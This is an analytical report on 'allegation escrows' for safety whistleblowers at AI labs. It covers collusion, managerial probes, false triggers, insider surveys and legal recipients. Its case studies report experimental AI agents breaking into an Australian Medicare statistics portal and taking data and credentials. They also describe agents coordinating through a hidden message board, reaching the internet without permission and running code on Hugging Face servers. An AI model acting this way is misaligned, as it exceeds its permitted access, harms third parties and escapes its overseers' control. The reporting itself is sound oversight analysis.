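This protection greatly limits how far the auditor can act on reports. The simplest version follows the reports some of the time and otherwise picks a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that it never beats purely random auditing by more than δ. With ten labs and a δ of 0.1, the auditor would pick the most-reported lab at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Their better method adds random noise to a running count of reports, but hiding one report to the same standard takes noise of roughly four reports or more, which would obscure a release of two or three deposits. For a regulator with so few reports, routine audits of every lab on a fixed schedule would protect depositors better.

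## Collusion, probes and false triggers

Secrecy protects dishonest depositors as well as honest ones. Two colleagues could agree on a false or exaggerated story and deposit it separately, or a manager could submit a probe to learn whether anybody has reported a problem. If several honest witnesses make the same mistake, their deposits may reach the threshold although nothing is wrong, which is a *false trigger*. Checking everyone's identity makes lying and probing riskier but doesn't prevent shared mistakes.

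### Colleagues who agree on a story

Ayres and Unkovic concede that collusion may be more likely in an escrow than among people who complain openly. A lone liar gains nothing from an escrow, because her report stays locked until somebody else tells the same lie. With a threshold of two, she needs one accomplice, and the recipient may then give their reports extra weight, believing that neither knew about the other. Matching details make independent reports more credible, but they are also what colluders can most easily arrange.

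Nobody knows how common false reports would be. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger cite an estimate that 2% to 10% of sexual assault reports at American universities are false, while Lee and Suen note that published estimates run from 1.5% to 90% (*Credibility of Crime Allegations*, 2020). There seems to be no estimate for safety reports at AI labs.

Even rare collusion could account for a large share of releases, because genuine releases would be rare too. Suppose a lab has five real problems a year, each with twenty witnesses who deposit at the 3% rate that Callisto's figures suggest. At a threshold of two, each problem has a 12% chance of release, which makes 0.6 genuine releases a year. One pair of colluders every two years would add 0.5 false releases a year, nearly half of the total.

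Exaggeration is probably a bigger danger than invention. Two engineers who are worried about a model might agree to call a postponed test canceled, believing that this serves a good cause. Both kinds of lie should be easier to expose at a lab than in a harassment case, because computer systems record what people do on them.

To detect collusion, Ayres and Unkovic propose checking whether the depositors had contact with each other. This could be a powerful test at a large university. Suppose 10% of honest pairs of accusers know each other, while all colluding pairs do. Finding contact would then multiply the odds of collusion by ten, and finding none would rule it out. At a lab, perhaps 95% of honest pairs have sat in the same meetings or exchanged messages, so nearly every pair would fail the test, and finding contact would multiply the odds of collusion by only about 1.05.

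The check is still somewhat useful when the depositors work on separate teams. The engineer, the operator and the editor in the rerun test may never have spoken to each other, which would be good evidence that they didn't invent the story together. But an escrow agent can't ask the lab for chat records to confirm this without revealing who the depositors are, so the agent would mostly have to rely on the depositors' own accounts.

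### Colleagues who compared notes

Staff often have good reasons to talk to each other. A careful engineer, for example, would ask an operator about a strange job before accusing anyone. If the agent treated all contact as suspicious, it would penalize the most careful depositors and teach dishonest ones to hide their conversations.

A threshold serves two purposes. It ensures that no depositor has to face the employer alone, which depends on the number of people, and it gives the recipient evidence, which depends on the number of independent observations. Suppose the engineer and the operator talk over lunch and then each deposit what they saw for themselves. Their deposits contain two independent observations, because the log entries and the recurring job existed before the conversation. If the operator saw nothing and deposits only because the engineer convinced him, there is only one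 observation. She still doesn't have to face the employer alone, but his deposit adds little evidence.

The agent could therefore ask every depositor what she saw herself, what she heard from others, and whom she has discussed it with. It could count people toward the threshold and separately tell the recipient how many independent observations the release contains. The same rule would allow joint deposits, so three colleagues who have already pieced a story together could sign one account, and the recipient would know that they wrote it together.

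Staff should also deposit their accounts before they talk to each other, if they can. If the engineer locked an account in March, a conversation over lunch in April can't have influenced it. Colluders will lie about their contacts, but the lie will be in writing, and a single message between them could later expose it.

### Managers who probe

Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to probes by a guilty person seeking revenge, or by a troll or journalist seeking a story. Callisto's counselors already have to screen out assailants who enter their own details. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, the risk of such entries is also why Callisto doesn't give survivors each other's details directly.

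Arun and colleagues defend against probes by exposing whoever files them, since a match gives the recipient every depositor's name. A harasser who filed a fake complaint against himself would have to explain it. He would learn nothing by choosing a threshold so high that the escrow would never release his deposit, because the matching procedure lets a probe detect only deposits that would be released with it.

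This defense assumes that the prober fears the law or public opinion, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest making fake deposits a crime. A manager who acts for the company has much less to fear. Suppose the manager who ordered the reruns deposits an accurate description of them. If nothing is released, he learns that nobody else has reported. If the deposits are released, the recipient sees his name, but only as one of two employees who reported a safety problem. His employer knows why he did it and won't punish him, and he can tell a regulator that he was sincerely worried.

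Callisto's remedy doesn't work well against the manager either. An assailant who poses as his own victim has to invent a survivor and keep up the act when a counselor calls. The manager can give his real workplace and a true story, and he knows more about the reruns than any honest witness.

The risk of triggering a release might deter the company from probing. If the engineer has already deposited a report, the manager's probe becomes the second report and sends her account to the regulator, which is what he is trying to prevent. So the defense works best when release is automatic and the recipient is outside the company. If the recipient is an executive, the company risks nothing by probing. Asking depositors what they want to do after a match, as Psst and Callisto Vault do, is also dangerous here, because the manager could use the match to make contact with the engineer.

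A probe does more harm if it arrives before the real deposits, because it lowers the effective threshold from two to one. When the engineer deposits in March, the escrow immediately releases her report along with the manager's, and the only other depositor is working against her. A threshold of three would force the company to find a second loyal employee, but it would also force the engineer to find a second honest witness, which would usually be harder.

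A lab escrow can make probing less attractive without stopping it completely. The agent could:

- ask all depositors to declare in writing that nobody at the company told them to deposit;
- interview them one at a time soon after they deposit, and ask a manager why he didn't simply stop the runs himself;
- send the recipient matched reports at once, but wait a random time, perhaps one to three months, before telling the depositors.

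With the delay, the manager could no longer conclude from a few quiet weeks that he was the only depositor, although he might still learn from a regulator's questions that he wasn't. Requiring a specific detail such as a job number would keep out vague probes about "irregular testing" that could match almost anything, but not probes from a manager who can look up the number. Banning managers from the escrow would be simpler, but some of the most serious problems may be visible only to them.

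### Flooding

Some attackers try to exhaust an escrow's resources rather than get information from it. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that people have uploaded terabytes of data to Callisto to drive up its running costs, and that Callisto therefore doesn't allow attachments. A similar ban would do more harm to a lab escrow, since a copy of a log can settle questions that a description leaves open. A limit of a few megabytes per deposit would be a better compromise.

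Plausible junk text is harder to deal with, and anyone with a language model can produce a lot of it. If a screener spends half an hour on each deposit, 300 fakes would take 150 hours. The fakes would also cause false matches. If the comparison wrongly matches 3% of unrelated pairs, each genuine deposit would match about nine of the fakes.

Advance registration keeps outsiders from making fake deposits. If each user can make only ten deposits a year, producing 300 fakes in a year would take thirty hostile employees.

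### Honest witnesses who are all wrong

Suppose twenty people can see part of a testing process, and there is a 5% chance that something is really wrong with it. If so, each of them has a 30% chance of depositing. If not, each still has a 5% chance, because innocent oddities sometimes look bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is real, once the deposits have reached the threshold, is

0.05*R* / (0.05*R* + 0.95*F*)

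where *R* is the chance of reaching the threshold if the problem is real, and *F* is the chance of reaching it if there is no problem.

| Threshold | Chance of release if the problem is real | Chance of release if it is not | Chance that a released problem is real | The same, with a misleading chat thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 26% | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 96% | 8% | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 89% | 1.6% | 75% | 31% |
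| 5 | 76% | 0.3% | 94% | 34% |

If twenty people each have a 5% chance of making a mistaken deposit, they will make one on average, and two would not be surprising. At a threshold of two, about five out of six releases would be false triggers. Four mistaken deposits would be surprising, and a threshold of four still catches 89% of the real problems.

A real problem would lead to six deposits on average, so silence from the other witnesses is evidence against one. If all twenty have had plenty of time to deposit and only two have done so, the chance that the problem is real falls below 1%. A recipient who gets two reports should therefore find out how many other people could have seen the same thing, and how long ago.

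Small witness pools produce far fewer false triggers. If only three people could have seen the problem, as in the rerun test, and two of them deposit a concern, the chance that the problem is real is about 61%. If ten people could have seen it, the same threshold of two gives a chance of about 34%. A threshold of two is therefore still sensible for problems that few people can see, but a problem visible to twenty people needs a threshold of about four, or a recipient who will begin with cautious questions.

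The share of releases that are real also depends on how often witnesses deposit. Suppose they deposit only 3% of the time when a problem is real and 0.5% of the time when it isn't. With twenty witnesses and a threshold of two, nearly 60% of releases would concern real problems, but the escrow would release only 12% of the real problems. Witnesses' reluctance to deposit makes false triggers less likely as well as real releases. If staff came to trust the escrow and use it more freely, the agent might have to raise the threshold for large groups.

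These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but in a lab they often won't. Suppose that when nothing is wrong, there is a 10% chance that somebody misreads the logs and posts an alarming message in a chat thread that all twenty witnesses follow, and that after reading it they are as likely to deposit as if the problem were real. At a threshold of four, the chance that a released problem is real then drops from 75% to 31% (last column of the table). Raising the threshold further hardly helps, because the same message can lead five or six people to deposit as well as four. In this example, no threshold raises the chance above about 34%.

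A dashboard that counts one run as five would have the same effect, and a news story about another lab hiding a failed test might too. An escrow hides deposits from other witnesses, but it can't stop staff from acting on a rumor they have already heard.

The remedy is again to count observations instead of people. If four depositors cite the same thread, the screener should treat them as one source until somebody has checked the logs. A depositor who read the thread and then opened the logs herself adds some evidence, but less than a colleague who noticed the runs unprompted.

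### Offenders who adapt to the rule

The calculation above treats the chance of wrongdoing as fixed, but people who know how others will judge accusations can plan accordingly. This matters most when a board or regulator adds up accusations about different events. Harel and Porat, in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, imagine a defendant who is 90% likely to have committed each of two unrelated crimes. If a conviction requires 95% certainty, the court must acquit him of both, even though the chance that he committed at least one is 99% if the two are independent. They argue that courts should sometimes convict on the combined probability.

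Pei and Strulovici use game theory to show how this rule can backfire in *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (2024), and explain the reasoning most fully in an earlier version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2021). In a lab version of their model, a manager has two opportunities to break a safety rule, and a different employee would witness each violation. Employees want to see violations punished, but some also hold grudges. Anyone who accuses the manager risks retaliation, which is worse if he keeps his job. The board dismisses him if the chance that he committed at least one violation is high enough, and he would lose far more from dismissal than he could gain from a violation.

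The only stable outcome is that the board sometimes dismisses the manager when both employees accuse him, and never otherwise. If one accusation were enough for dismissal, two would make it certain, and the manager would never break a rule. The board would then have no reason to believe any accusation, so he could break the rules safely.

Knowing this, the manager commits one violation at most. An employee who witnessed it can infer that her colleague probably saw nothing, so she expects to be the only accuser and becomes more reluctant to come forward. An employee who saw nothing but dislikes the manager thinks it more likely that the colleague has something to report, and becomes more willing to accuse the manager. As the penalty grows, employees who saw a violation end up hardly more likely to accuse the manager than those who didn't, so the board learns almost nothing from an accusation.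 If the board acts at a 10% chance of guilt, the manager breaks a rule almost 10% of the time, and 90% of the managers it dismisses are innocent.

More witnesses don't solve the problem. In the 2024 version, Pei and Strulovici extend the result to three or more violations, each with its own witness, and find that the board acts only if every witness accuses the manager. In a 2020 version, they find that the reports, even taken together, become less informative as the number of witnesses grows. Accusations become highly informative again if the board judges each violation separately. A milder penalty can also help, because the board can then act on a single accusation.

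The central assumption, that each violation has its own single witness, doesn't fit the rerun test, where three people saw traces of one act. An engineer who notices the extra runs therefore has more reason than usual to think somebody else has noticed something. The assumption is a much better fit for the broader threshold, which would release four unmatched concerns about different tests by the same evaluations team. A recipient who reasoned that at least one of the four was probably true would be following Harel and Porat's rule. A team leader who knew this could limit the number of violations to stay below the threshold.

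The large penalty is plausible for an individual manager, whose career might end, but less so for a company that stands to gain a great deal by releasing an AI system on time. The threat of retaliation certainly applies to labs too. In the model, a truthful witness holds back because she might turn out to be the only accuser. But an escrow with a threshold of two keeps a lone deposit locked, so she only has to decide whether she would want to be one of two accusers. Her colleague's likely silence lowers the chance of a match without making a match less desirable, so it would discourage her only if depositing had a downside of its own, such as the risk of a leak.

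Lee and Suen assume the opposite, that guilty people tend to offend repeatedly. A true victim then has more reason than a liar to expect support, and so is more willing to speak first. In one of their examples, a true victim thinks there is a 30% chance that another possible accuser exists, while a liar thinks there is a 10% chance. Here, 22% of victims and 8% of liars accuse immediately. If victims and liars are equally common, two immediate accusations are about eight times as likely against a guilty person as against an innocent one.

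Lee and Suen conclude that two reports from an escrow like Callisto's are less credible than two reports made in the open. Their example suggests that if a deposit carried no risk until it found a match, liars would deposit as readily as victims, and the factor of eight would fall to three, the ratio of 30% to 10%. Going first in public is a sign that an accuser expects others to back her up, and an escrow removes that sign along with the risk. They add that forcing every report through such a system could sometimes make victims less willing to come forward, which is another reason to keep direct reporting open.

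Lee and Suen's assumption fits better when a single act leaves several traces, because real wrongdoing gives a witness more reason to expect others to report it too. But Pei and Strulovici offer their result partly as a warning about what may happen once people have learned new rules, and past behavior can't rule that out. A lab that knew an escrow needed two matching reports could arrange its work so that no two employees saw the same evidence. An escrow that compared only job numbers would then never find a match, but a screener who could connect different traces of one event still might.

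## Who sees a problem inside a lab, and what keeps them from depositing

Labs already divide information among their staff, even without an escrow to defeat. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gave two examples in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, recorded in August 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described an open culture that still keeps key matters need-to-know. A man who had just left OpenAI had written that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. Koch guessed that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. They would be spread over several companies and many projects, leaving few witnesses to any one problem.

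### How many people would notice

The labs don't seem to publish how many employees can see a given test or log, so the witness pools below are guesses. They count only the people who would see enough to worry, not everyone with access. The chances of release come from the earlier binomial formula with a threshold of two, first using a 20% chance that each witness deposits and then the 3% that Callisto's figures suggest.

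| Concern | Likely witnesses | Pool | Release if 20% deposit | Release if 3% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement to a regulator | people who know both the facts and what the company said | 2–5 | 4–26% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Skipped or altered test | evaluators, computing staff, report editors | 3–10 | 10–62% | 0.3–3.5% |
| Security lapse | on-call responders and one or two technical teams | 5–20 | 26–93% | 0.9–12% |
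| Worrying model behavior | anyone who reads the model's outputs or logs | 0–50 | 0 to nearly 100% | 0–45% |
| Broken published commitment | anyone who knows the promise and can see the result | 20–200 | 93% to nearly 100% | 12–98% |

The pool for a skipped test is probably near the bottom of its range. Rerunning a test leaves log entries that might look odd even to someone unfamiliar with it, but skipping a test leaves no entries, so only someone who knew it was due will notice. The figures for a broken commitment apply to breaches that are easy to see, such as a promised safety report that never appears. If the company promised to run a test in a certain way, the pool is no bigger than the pool for the test itself.

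Some labs have very few people whose job is to notice safety problems. According to AIWI, xAI's safety organization had two or three people for most of 2025. If they were the only ones who knew which tests were due, deposits about a skipped test would have had at most about a 10% chance of being released from escrow. Meta's layoffs in October 2025 reportedly fell hardest on safety and privacy staff, including those who reviewed projects for risk (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). There seems to be no comparable information about Google DeepMind.

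The number of witnesses varies most for worrying model behavior, because it depends on whether a person reads the output. More than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers, who review and label Grok's output, told journalists that the chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. That many witnesses would have met almost any threshold. But labs also run huge numbers of automated tests whose output nobody reads, and if a model misbehaves in one of those, there may be no witnesses.

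### What insiders told AIWI

The best-known survey of lab staff is AIWI's. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI made a separate link for each company, passed the links around through its own network, and later added a public call for responses. The survey collected no names or contact details. He gave these early results, without saying how many people had answered:

- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
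- All of them doubted that the government would understand their concern or act on it.
- More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
- 55% worked at a company that claims to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that the policy existed.

Without the sample size, even a unanimous answer is hard to interpret. If only 20 people responded, all 20 could have given the same answer even if 14% of their colleagues disagreed. The respondents were also people a whistleblowing charity could reach. They are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, but they probably also know more about whistleblowing, so ignorance of support organizations may be more common than the survey suggests.

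AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors without asking for names, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. It has not yet published results.

The first finding is encouraging for an escrow. Half of the respondents had the same doubt that keeps the engineer in the rerun test from reporting, and one respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. An escrow lets people with these worries record what they saw without having to decide how serious it is.

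The second finding is a problem for escrow, because a deposit is only worth making if the recipient will act on it. The employee in the claimant's dilemma needed a 10% chance of a match. If she thinks the recipient will act only one time in four, a match is worth a quarter as much to her and she needs a 40% chance. An escrow that releases to a regulator nobody trusts to act could stay empty even if its secrecy were perfect.

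AIWI's case studies show what people did, which is better evidence than what they say in a survey. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. In all six that name the whistleblower, the person first raised the problem inside the company and later took it outside, and the company changed something each time. But only one of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, came from a lab whose main business is frontier AI. AIWI also could only study people who became known, and people whose warnings went nowhere are less likely to be in the collection.

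The other 16 cases reached the public through journalists who kept their sources anonymous. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. A reporter who hears the same story from several employees already does part of an escrow's job and can ask follow-up questions, but the result is a public accusation. Going to a reporter may therefore suit people who have documents better than an engineer who has seen five log entries.

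### Money, visas and loyalty

An escrow protects its users from standing alone. Some of what keeps lab staff quiet would be just as bad in company.

Equity is the clearest example. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of it, 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign an agreement when he left OpenAI. Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff can be dismissed at will and could lose large future payouts. A company can dismiss two people as easily as one. Shares also give employees a financial reason to stay silent even if nobody suspects them. If an employee owns $2 million of stock and a scandal would cut its value by 5%, disclosure would cost her $100,000 even if her name never came out.

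Labenz had no such stake when he raised concerns in 2022 as an outside tester of GPT-4. He went to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI dropped him from the testing program. He thinks his position was relatively easy because his income didn't depend on the company.

Foreign staff on work visas have more to lose. An engineer on an American H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. She might risk losing a bonus but not having to move her children. Nobody seems to have measured how often visa concerns keep AI staff quiet.

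Fear of surveillance starts well before anyone makes a report. Besides OpenAI's tool for tracing leaks, described earlier, employees have to worry about ordinary records of who asked about what. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. Another respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. An outside escrow could spare employees from having to ask by contacting everyone, but it should expect resistance. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

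Loyalty may matter as much as fear. Koch says that most insiders who raise concerns are on good terms with their employer, and that calling a whistleblowing lawyer feels to them like an extreme escalation. Many joined because they thought their lab would handle a dangerous technology better than its rivals, so reporting it to a regulator can look like helping a worse company. Such people usually raise their concerns internally first. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three-quarters of those who received awards for tips in 2021 had done so.

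A loyal employee would deposit more readily if the escrow released her concern to her own company's board, but a recipient inside the company makes it safer for managers to probe the escrow. One option is to let each depositor choose between the board and an outside body. The escrow would then need a rule for matched depositors who chose different recipients, and the safest rule is to ask both of them again.

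### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would have barred former staff from ever criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them. AIWI, relying on a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the agreements bound over 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release.

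An escrow seems ideally suited to this case. Each departing employee had all the evidence in a document that a computer could compare word for word with the next person's. The terms stayed in force for years, so there was no hurry. Each resignation also added a witness, as each new victim does in a harassment case.

If each of 500 people leaving had a 3% chance of depositing, the second deposit would have come after about 67 departures on average. Since the agreement threatened everyone with the same loss, 3% may be too high. At 0.3%, the chance of at least two deposits would still be about 44%.

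However, anyone who had signed might have broken the agreement just by describing it to an escrow agent. Many would have wanted a lawyer's opinion first, and an escrow staffed by lawyers could have given one. Signers had also kept their equity, so they had the most to lose from a leak. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, was the one who went public about the agreement. An escrow could have made the terms public earlier, without one person having to risk most of his family's wealth. But leavers already had strong evidence, since anyone who read the document knew what it required. They lacked others to come forward with.

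### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 was nearly the opposite case. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

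Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves data | nobody |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past runs | the security team |
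| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an inbox meant for tips from the public | the security team and anyone who approved the e-mail |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the e-mail, almost 36 hours later | the agency's cybersecurity team |
| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office, nine days after the e-mail | senior officials |

No one at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach for the first 54 days. The company found it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led it to search through what it called billions of runs. An escrow could not have helped during that period, however much staff trusted it, because there was no witness to deposit a concern.

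Over the next 29 days, members of the security team knew about the breach, and probably some managers and lawyers did too. The documents don't say how many people knew, but ten is a reasonable guess. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own.

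An employee who heard that explanation in August would probably have accepted it, so deposits would have been unlikely. Security teams often investigate before they notify, and until a scandal breaks, three weeks of silence looks like diligence. Anyone who was worried could have asked a colleague on the same team, but they had no deadline for telling the victim.

A discrepancy about credentials, such as passwords or access keys, would have suited an escrow better. In its e-mail of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence in its review that the model had accessed any. The public account from late September, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The later version may reflect further investigation. But someone who had seen credentials in the logs and then read the e-mail would have had good reason to wonder whether it was accurate. Very few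 people are likely to have seen both, which is why misleading statements to regulators have the smallest pool in the first table.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had more witnesses. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation could continue. Within weeks, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

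These signals were complementary, and a good screener would have matched them because both described the same unusual message board. One deposit from each group would have met a threshold of two on 27 June, early enough to make a difference. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

But neither group had an obvious reason to use an escrow. They had found a technical fault that they could report openly, and the on-call staff judged it tolerable. An internal incident log could have linked the May observation to the June alert faster, without secrecy or a threshold.

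Months before the attack, two other employees e-mailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. There were already two employees willing to use their names. They needed someone who wasn't bound by the company's release schedule to read their e-mails. An escrow with an outside recipient would have given them such a reader, but so would an ordinary report to the same recipient.

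### When staff organized in the open

Lab employees have sometimes acted together without escrow. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, the vast majority of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. Secrecy would only have slowed them down, because they all knew what had happened and each new signature made it safer for others to sign.

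The employees in the 2023 revolt also shared a financial interest in Altman's return. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that his return promised to make their equity worth millions of dollars. A safety complaint usually threatens that equity, so the speed of the revolt is weak evidence of whether the same people would sign a letter to delay a model.

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 is a closer comparison. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to speak about serious risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". The signatories had found each other and agreed on a text, which is more coordination than most escrows have achieved.

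They could not give details. Platformer noted that the letter had few specifics and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. The one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage came from Kokotajlo, who said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time.

That was a weak safety signal, secondhand and easy to deny. An escrow could have helped by taking a separate account from each person who believed it, recording what each had seen and what each had only heard, and giving the accounts to someone who could ask Microsoft for its test records. The letter, which brought publicity and political attention, could still have gone ahead, and matched accounts would have made it stronger.

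Since then, insiders seem to have become less willing to sign their names. AIWI finds that in 2025 and early 2026, anonymous disclosures through journalists far outnumbered public ones. This suggests some demand for an escrow, although a journalist can publish in days.

### The cost of waiting

A match that arrives after the model has shipped may do little good. Labenz recalls a gap of about six months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch. In August 2025, Koch thought that METR, an outside testing organization, had gotten about four weeks with GPT-5 before release, which Koch considered an improvement. Insiders had said in April that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days.

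Suppose ten people see a problem and each has a 20% chance of depositing a report, at a random time over the next six months. The chance of at least two deposits is 62% within six months, but only about 4% within the first four weeks. If one report were enough, the four-week chance would be 27%. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia lasted 29 days, so an escrow with ten potential depositors would probably have disclosed nothing in that time.

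Concerns can also become urgent before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal did so during internal training and testing, when no launch date would have prompted anyone to hurry.

Most of the loss comes from people depositing at different times. If everyone who was ever going to deposit did so within four weeks, the chance of a match in that period would be the full 62%. The escrow agent could ask all enrolled staff on the first of every month whether they had noticed anything that bothered them. Each person would expect colleagues to answer the same question that week, which makes coordination easier. The agent could also ask an extra time if the company announced a launch.

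Even this is too slow for a problem that could cause serious harm within days. The form should display this warning before people write anything, with a lawyer's telephone number next to the deposit button.

### Pooling deposits across labs

One escrow for all the labs would have more deposits to compare. Suppose the same bad practice exists at five labs, with five witnesses at each, and each witness has a 3% chance of depositing. If the threshold is two deposits, the chance of any release is about 4% with five separate escrows and about 17% with a shared one.

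The extra matches gained by pooling deposits across labs are weaker evidence, though. If an engineer at Anthropic and an engineer at OpenAI both report that somebody reran a failed test, they are describing different events, so neither corroborates the other, and each is still the only accuser of her own employer. Pooling also produces more false matches. Ten deposits at each of five labs form 225 pairs if the agent compares them only within each lab, and 1,225 if it compares them all. With the 3% error rate measured for news reports, and no true matches, false matches would rise from about 7 to about 37.

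Some concerns are about the same issue at more than one company. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool that stores software. If another lab used the same tool, a deposit from its security staff would be direct evidence about the same flaw. Concerns about standard contract terms, demands from a shared customer, or the conduct of a shared supplier could also match across labs.

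Other concerns could be about separate events that form a pattern. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. AIWI found failures to protect children at several companies within a year. Earlier deposits about either problem could have justified a general warning to the industry that named no company and passed on no deposit. The agent would still wait for deposits from two people at the same lab, the ordinary threshold, before releasing an accusation against that lab.

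Outside testers would be especially useful in a shared escrow, since the same people may see several labs' models. Koch says it is unclear whether testers are allowed to use the labs' internal whistleblowing systems, and a tester who annoys a lab can lose access to its next model. Employees also move between labs. Someone who has left OpenAI for Anthropic may feel freer to describe what she saw at OpenAI, and she would already be enrolled in a shared escrow.

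## Where a released report goes and what the law protects

In June, the escrow in the rerun test holds three matching deposits and must release them to someone. A good recipient could obtain the lab's logs, would have no reason to punish the depositors, and could lawfully hear everything they know. No available recipient meets all three conditions.

### Possible recipients

| Recipient | What it can do | Who could retaliate | What depositors may share |
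|---|---|---|---|
| The depositors, through a lawyer | compare evidence and choose the next step | the company, if anyone leaks | with the lawyer, trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law |
| The company's internal channel | open the logs, delay a launch | managers who learn the names | nearly everything, within need-to-know rules |
| The board | overrule executives | executives who learn the names | nearly everything |
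| An outside auditor | inspect whatever its contract allows | the company, which can also replace the auditor | whatever the company has agreed to |
| A regulator | investigate, and sometimes sue | the company, if the regulator's questions point to someone | in confidence, trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law |
| The press | publish | the company | no trade secrets |

The internal channel can act fastest, because the people who run it can ask for the logs the same afternoon, but it also exposes depositors most to retaliation. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the victim had first reported internally in 95% of the retaliation cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented. Part of that figure reflects how common internal reporting is, since three-quarters of successful SEC tipsters had also reported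 internally. If the two groups were comparable, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. The groups aren't quite comparable, because a company can't punish a tipster it has never heard of, but that is also a reason to prefer an outside recipient.

A board can stop an executive from rushing a launch. But directors usually depend on executives to get the logs, so the names of the people who filed the report are safe only if the board hires its own investigator.

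Among regulators, the California Attorney General is the obvious choice for most lab staff. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General can pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing risks to trade secrets and security (Counsel Stack). From 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an anonymized yearly summary under Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 (Public.Law). If only one group reports in a year, its employer could learn a lot even from this summary.

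Depositors should know that their reports may be forwarded before they agree to anything. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI safety were asked to report informally to a White House office. Someone who trusts the state of California may not want her account to reach that office.

The press can publish within days but can't force a lab to hand over its logs. Transformer observes that whistleblowers usually turn to journalists only as a last resort, after raising the matter internally more than once. An escrow shouldn't send anything to a newspaper automatically. Depositors who want publicity can seek it themselves after getting advice.

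### Telling depositors before anyone else

In a *staged release*, depositors learn of a match and must consent before their reports go further. Psst and Callisto Vault already work roughly this way. A lab escrow could stage its releases as follows.

1. The agent locks the original accounts, so nobody can later revise them to fit.
2. A lawyer calls each depositor separately, says that there is a match, and doesn't say who the others are.
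3. The lawyer explains which laws apply and summarizes the other evidence, leaving out anything that would identify its source.
4. Each depositor chooses a recipient, and whether to give her name, within a week. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. If enough of them agree on a recipient, the lawyer sends their accounts together. The rest stay sealed.

The lawyer also has to watch for conflicts of interest. The operator needs his own lawyer if it turns out that he started the extra runs on someone's orders.

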